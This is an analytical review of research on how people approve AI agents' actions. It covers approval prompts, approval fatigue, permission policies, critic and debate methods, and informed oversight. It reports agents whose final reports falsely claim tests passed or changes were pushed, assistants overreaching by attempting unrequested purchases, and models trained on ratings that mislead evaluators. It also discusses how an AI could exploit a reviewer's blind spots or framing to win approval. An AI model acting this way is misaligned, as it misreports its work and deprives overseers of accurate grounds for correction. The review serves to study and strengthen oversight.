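An approval prompt usually describes only the next step, which can look harmless even when an earlier step caused a problem. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the individual invoices into a report and, several steps later, asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is right and the agent is allowed to send files, so the request looks acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognize it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a message to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

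They compared four prompts:

- a short description of the action, as in a conventional prompt;
- the description with exact details, such as the file and the recipient;
- the exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in time order;
- the same facts as in the third prompt, organized around their combined consequence.

In the invoice example, a sentence above the buttons in the fourth prompt explains that the agent built the attachment from the individual invoices and would now send it to the auditor. The reader has to judge whether that breaks the instructions.

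The participants were 80 unpaid volunteers from social media, with 20 assigned to each prompt. Each person reviewed 12 proposals, half of which broke the user's instructions. The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of rule-breaking proposals that people approved. Someone can get a perfect rate by refusing everything, so the researchers also counted how many safe proposals people approved.

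| | Short description | Exact details | Instructions and log | Combined consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals approved (of 120) | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Safe proposals approved (of 120) | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
| Comprehension questions right | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
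| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The unsafe approval rate fell by about 31 percentage points from the first prompt to the fourth, and about 23 of those points came before the researchers reorganized anything. Comprehension rose by about 25 points, 20 of them from added information. People given the short description could not have known what the agent had done earlier, however carefully they read. They were like comparison-group patients in decision-aid trials who received no relevant information.

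The benefit of organizing the same facts is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the fourth prompt lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true difference with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Comprehension rose by 5.1 points, with an interval from a 4.1-point loss to a 14.8-point gain. The evidence that the fourth prompt saved time, about five seconds per decision, is slightly better.

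The fourth prompt also made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several linked steps, where it might have helped most. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe proposals with the log and 7 of 30 with the combined consequence. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to convey such a chain.

The 960 decisions came from only 80 people, so a few unusually careful or careless volunteers could have shifted a group's results. The researchers assigned people to prompts but did not say they did so at random, and they had not registered their analysis in advance. The large difference between the first and last prompts is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller differences could easily be.

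### How the best prompt compares with a decision aid

Hossain and colleagues based the fourth prompt on four principles, each of which has a rough counterpart in a decision aid:

| Principle | What the prompt shows | Nearest part of a decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the user's intent | The original restriction, word for word | The page on what matters to the reader |
| Bind the review to the exact action | The actual tool, file and recipient | The description of each option |
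| Compose the consequence | The combined effect of the action and the steps before it | The benefits and harms |
| Keep every claim checkable | Links to the recorded events, with gaps shown as gaps | The citations and statements of uncertainty |

The match is weakest for the first principle. A decision aid helps people work out what they want, whereas the prompt repeats what they have already asked for. That works well if their instruction was clear and covered the case, but users often don't foresee what an agent will propose.

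The prompt also lets the user only approve or refuse. It includes no other option, such as sending a new report with only the totals, and doesn't state what will happen to the rest of the task if the user refuses. A booklet that described only a knee replacement and asked the patient to accept or decline it would not count as a decision aid.

The prompt's facts come from a separate program that records what the agent actually does, without using the agent's own account. In this respect the prompt is stricter than the essential criteria for decision aids, which don't rule out authors with a stake in the choice.

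The record still has to be right. In a separate test without human reviewers, the program flagged 107 of 120 unsafe proposals (89.2%). It flagged 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but only 51 when part of the record was missing. A reviewer who trusts the summary may miss whatever the program missed. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice when a summary is wrong, and they say this needs to be studied next.

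It may not be necessary to ask a person about violations that the program can recognize. When the program blocked suspicious or unclear actions, a small AI agent broke the rules in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52. A second agent broke them in 7, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer safe tasks out of 120, a small loss.

### What would happen with 1,000 proposals?

In the experiment, half the proposals were unsafe. In ordinary use, the share is probably much smaller. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposals are unsafe and that people make errors at the same rates as in the experiment:

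| | Short description | Combined consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals approved (of 20) | 11 | 5 |
| Safe proposals refused (of 980) | 82 | 139 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 10% | 10% |
| Total review time | 4.5 hours | 9.2 hours |

The times treat each median as if it were an average, so they are only approximate.

With the better prompt, people stop about six more unsafe proposals, but they also refuse 57 more safe ones and spend almost five more hours reviewing. That is about nine wrong refusals and 46 minutes for each additional unsafe proposal stopped. The extra time is well spent if the proposal would have emptied a bank account, but not if it would have put a meeting on the wrong calendar. The number of extra wrong refusals is also uncertain, because it depends on a difference of only seven safe proposals in the experiment.

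Overall accuracy is a bad way to compare the prompts when unsafe proposals are rare. Someone who approved all 1,000 of these proposals without reading them would be right 98% of the time. In the experiment, people made the right decision 68.3% of the time with the short description and 80.8% with the combined consequence. With the same error rates, they would be right on 90.7% and 85.6% of these 1,000 proposals, so the short description would score higher.

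The error rates would probably change if unsafe proposals were rarer. Volunteers have good reason to be suspicious when half the proposals are unsafe, but a user who sees one unsafe proposal in 50 learns that approving is almost always right. That user will probably refuse fewer safe proposals and miss more unsafe ones. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur.

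### Approval fatigue

People seem to refuse much less often in real use than the volunteers did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In the example of 1,000 proposals, people would approve only 91% with the short description and 85% with the combined consequence.

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because a careful reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine. To distinguish careful approval from habit, researchers have to include requests that they know to be dangerous. The software blog Hyrax reports that in such a test by Anthropic, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89%.

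At the testers' overall rate, about 17 of the 20 unsafe proposals in the example would be approved, compared with 11 at the rate for Hossain's short description. But these figures are second-hand, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own automated review. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests they read some requests. People may pay more attention to a plan because it shows where the work is going, but they may also reject a safe plan because they would do the job differently.

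Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to click "approve" repeatedly stop paying close attention. Some users avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a restricted environment, and others switch off permission checks entirely.

Software practitioners describe much the same behavior. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 of them about how they handle permission requests. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. These are self-reports, so the true rates of careless approval may be higher. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Saving attention for risky requests is sensible if people can recognize them from the prompt.

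*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 review of how agents ask for approval, found that most prompts in actual products show a one-line command with no explanation. This is close to the least informative prompt in Hossain's experiment, and a command can be harder to understand than a short description in plain English.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, including some security flaws that had not yet caused harm. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). People are more likely to report problems than uneventful use, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how often approval fails.

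Zhong and colleagues propose asking for approval later, once the user can inspect the agent's changes. Their system keeps those changes separate from the user's real files until the user has reviewed them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the system held the changes from the other three for the user to accept or reject. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions with the user and matched the usual success rate of 99%. Inspecting a list of changed files is easier than predicting what a command will change. The system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password.

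### Do rules set in advance work better?

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to let people decide once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 American adults who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and an airport trip. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its task. The other seven went beyond the task, which Yan calls overreach. For example, the assistant tried to buy an airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

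One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For another 44, an AI model allowed some actions and sent the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The remaining 35 set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The people who set rules blocked the least overreach:

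| | Approved every action | AI model reviewed first | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, rule-setters blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved actions case by case (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap with the second group lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan first assigned people to all three groups at random, then recruited more people only for the rules group. The gap with case-by-case approval was 25 points in the original random sample, so the later recruits did not create it, although that sample included only 16 rule-setters.

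The rules automatically allowed little overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant referred most decisions back to them during the day. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is harder to explain why rule-setters approved so much more when asked. They saw only the actions covered by their own "ask" rules, so their 66.8% approval rate can't be compared directly with the other groups' rates. But this selection can't explain why they blocked less overall, because that measure counts all seven actions for everyone. One guess is that people who have just set up protections relax and treat a prompt as a sign that the protections are working, but Yan's experiment can't test this.

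Approving overreach is not always a mistake. Ninety percent of the participants who were asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which most people would probably consider helpful. Excluding the phone call, rule-setters still approved 61% of the overreach they saw, compared with 32% for people who reviewed every action. Participants were also not spending their own money or exposing their own messages.

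A "never" rule would have blocked every request to read private information without stopping any necessary work, because all of those requests went beyond the task. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Those who chose "ask" could not have known what requests would come, and keeping the decision open must have seemed prudent.

Setting rules did not clearly save time. People who set rules spent an average of 129 seconds on permissions, including setup, compared with 142 seconds for people who reviewed every action, but the difference could be due to chance. Over weeks of use, setup would take up a smaller share of that time, and any saving might grow. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the group that blocked the least.

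### Feeling sure of a wrong answer

Better access to evidence can also make people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged whether eight finished answers from a web-browsing agent were correct. Half the answers were wrong.

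For four answers, they used the agent's ordinary log with its screenshots. For the other four, they used an interface that also listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and set out the agent's assumptions. It linked each item to the evidence.

People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 seconds with the log. Accuracy was similar, at 77.1% (37 of 48 judgments) with the new interface and 72.9% (35 of 48) with the log. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new interface did not help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgments came from people accepting more of the right answers.

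It did change how confident they felt, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What the person did | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the ordinary log, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than a right one, and that doubt could have prompted them to check again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases. There were only 11 wrong acceptances per interface, and the confidence interval for the increase only just excludes zero, so this result needs repeating with more people.

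This may be because the check marks reflected the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the interface marked that requirement as met. In an earlier round of the research, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants correctly judged only 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the process, compared with 65% when they saw a summary organized around the requirements, though the tasks were not evenly divided between the designs.

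In Hossain's experiment, by contrast, more information brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the result (lower is better), fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the combined consequence. That prompt drew on an independent record and gave no verdict, which may have kept people alert. But people in one study judged proposed actions and in the other judged finished answers, so comparing the two doesn't show why the results differed.

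*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gave people working copies of the web pages the agent had relied on, with the relevant parts highlighted, instead of check marks. Fourteen people each checked eight answers and corrected any they thought were wrong. When they ended up with the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with these pages and 168 seconds with the agent's log and links. Average confidence across all the tasks rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7.

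Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, which is four more right answers out of 56 and could easily be chance. When the agent was wrong, people submitted the right answer 19 out of 28 times with the working pages and 17 times with the log. Some participants used the pages to check the answer themselves, while others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the steps they expected. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future interfaces could require people to inspect particular evidence before accepting an answer.

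### Would a quiz or explaining back help?

A comprehension check might expose this kind of false confidence before someone clicks "approve". Two limited searches of preprints found no experiment in which people had to pass a quiz, or explain a proposal in their own words, before approving an agent's action or AI-written code. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere, but the idea has far less evidence behind it than decision aids do.

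Software development would be a natural place to try it, because people already approve AI-written code that they don't understand. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, a 2026 study of student projects, describes students who added such code without knowing why it worked. One student later struggled with even the simplest parts of the programming language when the code needed changing. Salerno and colleagues cite another study in which students with coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well.

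Professionals have trouble keeping up too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a 2026 survey of developers, 140 of 202 agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with code written by agents. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, another 2026 survey, 158 of 225 developers found AI-written code changes harder to approve than human ones. Forty-seven of those 158 mentioned problems of ownership and communication, such as having no accountable author who could explain the change and answer questions.

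For the invoice proposal, a comprehension check could ask, "What information does the attached report contain?" A program could mark the reply against the independent record. It should not use the agent's own account, because if the agent had misdescribed the report, the program could mark a wrong answer as correct. Teach-back would be harder to automate, as it is with patients.

The questions would also take time. At 15 seconds each, they would add more than four hours to 1,000 approvals, and people might soon answer them as automatically as they click "approve". Asking at random before one approval in 20 would add only about 13 minutes, but on average only one of the 20 unsafe proposals would come with a question. Asking only about risky proposals would catch more of the unsafe ones, but something other than the tired reviewer would have to identify which proposals were risky.

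## Can approval be meaningful when the AI knows more than the person?

Marking a comprehension check requires knowing the right answers. For the invoice report, these come from an independent record of the agent's actions, but for a more ambitious proposal, the AI may be the only source. A person could then answer every question correctly and still approve something harmful, because the questions test only whether she understood what the AI told her. Approval can still be meaningful when the AI knows more than the person, just as a patient's consent is when the surgeon knows more. But either someone other than the AI must be able to check the parts of its account that matter, or the person must be able to limit the damage if the account is wrong.

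### An AI that explains itself and asks first

Some researchers hope that capable AI systems will help people supervise them. In *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) wants AI that helps people stay informed about what it is doing, clarify their own preferences, make better decisions and correct its mistakes. He calls such an AI corrigible. One design he considers is an approval-directed agent, which chooses actions by predicting how happy a person would be with each.

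Seth Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, calls a similar idea "do what I mean and check". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) He compares an AI that works this way to a good employee. Before preparing a report for the first time, she tells her boss which report she will prepare, where the information will come from and when she will finish. If he wants a European division, she shows him the possible plans before committing to one, even if she is sure her choice would work, because each plan opens some opportunities and closes others.

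The first example is teach-back with the roles reversed. The employee explains the instruction back, and the boss corrects any misunderstanding. This can work however much the employee knows, because the boss knows what he meant. With the European plans, by contrast, the boss can say which one he prefers, but he depends on the employee to tell him what each would lead to.

Herd thinks the approach could work if AI improves slowly enough for people to question each version and rebuild it when they don't like the answers. He also warns that an AI built to follow instructions might manipulate the person giving them. In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he is less confident that the approach will be easy but more confident that developers will try it.

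### What the clinical tools depend on

Decision aids and teach-back rely on four conditions that an AI's proposal may not meet.

Patient decision aids cover choices with few options. A knee patient can have surgery or non-surgical treatment, and the aid describes both. An AI may have considered thousands of plans, so even if it describes three of them fairly, it has chosen which three the person sees.

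The figures in patient decision aids come from following earlier patients, which is how researchers know that about 80 in 100 people have less pain after a knee replacement. An AI can always produce a figure such as "80% likely to succeed", but for a new kind of plan the figure is only the AI's own estimate.

The right answers are available from someone other than the proposer. A surgeon who recommends an operation does not decide its complication rate, and the patient can look it up or ask another surgeon.

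A decision aid's author can declare their interests, and the IPDAS criteria require the aid to name its funder, so readers know what to be suspicious of. An AI company can disclose who built a system and who pays for it, but it can't disclose everything the system learned to pursue in training.

Even when all four conditions hold, the medical evidence is indirect, because the Cochrane reviewers excluded material meant to obtain consent to a recommended option.

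How much of this carries over depends on who can check the proposal. Suppose a hospital director is the principal, the person an AI acts for and whose approval it seeks. The AI brings her three proposals. The first is to buy a different artificial knee. The second is to replace the hospital's records software with 200,000 lines of code that the AI has written. The third is to release an engineered bacterium throughout the hospital to displace drug-resistant strains, based on a theory that no scientist can follow.

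| | New artificial knee: experts can check | New software: people can check only with AI help | Engineered bacterium: nobody can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few options | Surgeons can add any the AI left out | Another AI can suggest alternatives | The AI decides what the options are |
| Figures from experience | Yes, from patients who have the implant | Partly, from test runs and similar projects | None for the long-term effects |
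| Someone else has the right answers | Yes | Only if the checking AI is reliable and independent | No |
| Declared interests | The experts can declare theirs | Two AI systems may share a bias that neither can declare | Nobody can tell whether the AI's declaration is complete |

### When experts can check

The clinical tools can be applied to the first proposal almost unchanged. The director doesn't need to know orthopedics, because a surgeon who had no part in the proposal can verify the figures, write a short comprehension check and ask her to explain the choice in her own words. The main demand is on the surgeon's time.

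Understanding is only part of what the director needs. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, access to what is going on, the authority to act, and procedures for raising and fixing problems. A director who understands a purchase but can't cancel it has little oversight of it. They also warn that a supervisor may see only the final result while another company controls the logs, and that an agent's confident account can encourage automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. These are the workshop's judgments, which the group did not test.

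The surgeon also has to examine the evidence itself, not just the AI's summary of it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what coding agents said they had done with logs of what they did in 5,851 real sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, an agent's final report mentioned about one action in 11. Most of that omission is unavoidable, because a report that listed every action would be as long as the log.

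False claims are a bigger problem than omissions. One report said all the tests had passed, although the agent had never run them. Another said the agent had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no such command.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift towards the original plan. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences made up of six types of action, such as reading a file or running a command, and compared how well the report's sequence matched the plan with how well it matched the log. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). If this is right, a person who approves a plan is most likely to get a report that resembles it when the agent has done something else.

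Part of the correlation comes from the method of measurement, though. A report can match the plan better than it matches the log only when the agent has departed from the plan by skipping or reordering steps, so some correlation would appear even if the reports' contents were random. The false claims are a stronger reason than the correlation for an expert to look at the log.

### When people need another AI to check

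No team at the hospital can read 200,000 lines of code before the director has to decide, but another AI system can. It could act as a critic, listing faults for a person to confirm. Or two systems could debate, one arguing for the proposal and one against, while a person judges. Both methods rely on the idea that a fault is easier to confirm than to find.

McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested AI critics on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, with fewer false reports. The human reviewers helped mainly by rejecting bad criticism, which is useful because a director who receives 50 warnings needs to know which are real.

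Researchers have mostly tested debate with questions about a story that the judge can't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people who knew the story argue for different answers. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing from only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more skilled, but less accurate when a single adviser was more skilled.

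Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. The debates closed 70% of the gap to a perfect score, far more than a decision aid does, although choosing between two answers is easier than most medical knowledge tests.

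A later experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), tested people on claims about Covid-19, on which many already had strong opinions. They judged the claims about 10 percentage points more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after hearing from one. But debate doesn't help in every form. An earlier study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish and colleagues, 2022), found no benefit when each side argued only once.

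These experiments are encouraging for the software proposal because a critic can often point to something a person can check. In the story experiments, debaters could quote the text. Even if the director doesn't understand the code, a critic of the records software could show her that an allergy entered in a patient's record disappears when the record is reopened.

However, a second AI is not automatically an independent check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to decide whether the log supported an agent's claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model judged 66 of the claims supported, and the human reader 36. The model accepted 37 claims that the human rejected, and rejected only seven that the human accepted. Simple matching rules couldn't settle these claims, so they were probably harder than average. The checker also came from the same family of models as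 most of the agents, and models may favor work that resembles their own. This model was asked to give a verdict, and one rewarded for finding faults might be less lenient.

If two checkers each miss 10% of serious faults and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, the second checker adds nothing and 10% still get through. Using systems from different companies may help, but those systems may have learned from much of the same material.

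### When the AI is a persuasive explainer

An AI that explains its own proposal can influence the person who has to judge it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied models trained on human ratings of their answers. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to check each answer. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 points for programming problems. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, but the training rewarded answers that people rated as correct, so a convincing wrong answer could earn the same reward as a right one.

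These models were fairly weak by current standards, and later evidence suggests that AI has become very persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) studied political conversations with nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a 2026 preprint also led by Hackenburg, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

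These results are a reason not to let the AI that made a proposal also run the teach-back. Each round of explanation gives it another chance to persuade. When a person hesitates, the AI can treat her doubt as a misunderstanding to correct, even if the doubt is justified. However, explaining a proposal is different from persuading someone to donate, and an AI instructed to explain both sides may have much less influence.

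*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a wiki entry, described the incentive problem before these experiments. In it, one agent takes an action and another rewards it based on an estimate of how good the action is. Pursuing a high estimate amounts to pursuing a good action only if the estimate is "efficient", which means that the agent can't predict where the reviewer will be wrong. This is a problem even if the reviewer is smarter than the agent. If the hospital's AI has learned that the director checks costs carefully but infection risks carelessly, it can expect proposals with higher infection risks to get better ratings than they deserve.

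One response is to reward the AI for its explanation as well as its action. Christiano suggests adding the reviewer's rating of the action to a score for how informative the explanation is. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this goes wrong when a good explanation would lower the action's rating.

Suppose a risky proposal is rated 9 if the AI explains it vaguely and 4 if the AI explains it fully, and a full explanation adds 3 points. The AI does better by being vague, because it scores 9 instead of 7. Raising the bonus to 6 points would bring the score for a full explanation to 10. But a mediocre proposal that is rated 5 and easy to explain would then score 11. The AI might choose it over a better proposal that is rated 7 but is hard to explain, and so earns only 3 of the 6 bonus points and scores 10.

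### When nobody can check

The director could learn everything the AI tells her about the engineered bacterium and explain how it displaces the dangerous strains, how many infections it should prevent and why it won't spread beyond the hospital. A perfect score on a comprehension check would show only that she had absorbed the AI's account, which could still be false. If it is, learning it better may make her more confident in approving a mistake.

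Teach-to-goal would make this worse if the AI had also written the answer key. To pass the check, a director might have to give up the best objection anyone has raised, which is that the bacterium might transfer its genes to other bacteria, as bacteria often do.

There are three replies to this problem, each of which helps with some proposals.

The first is that people can consent to a choice if they understand its consequences, even if they don't understand the mechanism. Patients take drugs without knowing how they work, and doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without fully understanding why it stabilizes mood. By this argument, the director doesn't need to understand the AI's theory any more than a patient needs to understand pharmacology.

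That is right, but the patient can ignore the mechanism because trials have shown what the drug does to people. If researchers can test an AI's proposal in the same way, nobody has to understand the theory behind it, and experts can check the results. Researchers could often test a new drug designed by an AI this way, but not the bacterium, because its worst effects might take decades to appear and nobody can recall it after its release.

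The AI's record on earlier proposals is also evidence, but weaker than it may seem. If 300 similar proposals have all gone well, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. That rate may be acceptable for a purchase but not for an irreversible release. The record is also little help in judging a proposal unlike the earlier ones.

The second reply is that independent critics or a debate could provide the missing check. Jenkins and colleagues suggest designing agents to seek critique or debate from other agents before acting. This could make some proposals that seem uncheckable checkable, for example if a critic finds an error in the theory and a biologist can confirm the error. But if the debate depends on claims that no person can verify, the director is choosing whichever AI argues better. The story experiments don't cover this situation, because the text contained the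 answer and the researchers knew it.

A debate between AI systems can still help a person decide whether to approve a proposal when she can't tell which system is right, because serious disagreement between capable systems is a good reason to wait. Agreement is weaker evidence that the proposal is safe, since the systems may be making the same mistake.

The third reply is that the director can approve limits and reversible steps instead of the whole plan. She could allow a six-month test in a sealed laboratory, with a fixed budget and an outside team that can end it. She still wouldn't know whether the theory was right, but she would know what she was risking. An expert in laboratory safety could check the seals without understanding the theory.

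This seems the best of the three replies, because it replaces a question nobody can answer with one that people can. But someone has to decide which steps are reversible, and if the director relies on the AI for that, she is again trusting a judgment she may be unable to check. A series of steps that each look safe can also add up to something she would never have approved, as in the invoice experiment, so she would need to check the combined effect before allowing each new step.

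The limits also have a downside. If the bacterium really would save hundreds of lives, those people would die if it weren't released. Never approving what nobody can check would rule out some of the most valuable things an AI might discover. This loss is easier to accept if the refusal is temporary, while researchers look for a way to test the idea.

### Does predicting approval mean learning a person's values?

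An AI that seeks informed approval has to anticipate what the person would want to know and what she would object to. People disagree about how many of her values it has to learn to do this. If it needs nearly all of them, "do what I mean and check" loses much of its appeal, because that approach was supposed to avoid the difficult task of giving an AI the right values.

Herd argues that the AI only has to learn what people tend to mean by what they say. In his example, an employee is sure that her boss, deep down, wants a vacation, but she doesn't clear his calendar for a month because she knows he would dislike having the decision made for him. An AI that simply pursued the boss's deeper wishes might book the vacation, while one that follows instructions would ask him first.

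A counterargument is that what people mean depends on what they value. A boss who asks for more sales of one product doesn't mention the company's other products, but a good employee knows that he wouldn't want to ruin them. An employee who knows that the boss dislikes having decisions made for him also knows something about his values. An AI that interpreted every instruction perfectly, and always acted on its interpretation, might behave exactly like one that shared the boss's values.

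Christiano accepts that the AI has to learn some preferences but thinks a rough idea of them is enough. An AI doesn't need an accurate model of a person to predict that she doesn't want it to lie to her, or that she wants it to turn off when she presses the off button. If it is considering an action because the action would manipulate her, it should easily predict that she would object.

He reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, that such predictions may look easy only from a human point of view. Christiano replies that judging whether someone is being misled is easier than devising a strategy to mislead them, so an AI that can devise the strategy should also be able to make that judgment. He acknowledges that his argument mostly applies to situations like those in the AI's training, and that a learned ability to predict objections could fail elsewhere.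 A proposal people can't check, like the bacterium, is likely to fall outside those situations.

Christiano's argument is convincing for outright lies but weaker for explanations that mislead by leaving things out, because the AI has to know what matters to the person before it can tell which omissions would mislead her. A coding agent that has taken 59 actions and can mention only four needs some idea of which four the user cares about. The AI therefore has to learn more about a person's values than that she dislikes being lied to, but it doesn't need to know them all in advance because it can ask, as a surgeon can ask the knee patient about holiday plans.

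An AI that can predict a person's values may not share them, just as a fraudster may know exactly what his victim values. Such an AI could accurately predict her objections and use the prediction to avoid provoking them. Learning her values therefore doesn't ensure that an AI will do what she would want, and accurate prediction makes a badly motivated AI more dangerous.

Predicting approval is also difficult because a person's answer can depend on how the information is presented. In the older experiment that Farmer and colleagues describe, far more patients chose a medicine when they read its benefit as a relative risk than as an absolute one, although both descriptions were accurate. An AI predicting whether a patient would approve "if informed" would therefore get different answers depending on which description it assumed he would read. If it aimed for the highest predicted approval,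 it would present the benefit as a relative risk.

The AI therefore needs a rule for choosing between accurate explanations that doesn't depend on which one gets its proposal approved. Writers of decision aids already have such rules, such as giving absolute risks and presenting the good and bad features of every option in a balanced way. The AI can follow these rules without knowing much about the patient's values, and someone else can check whether it did.
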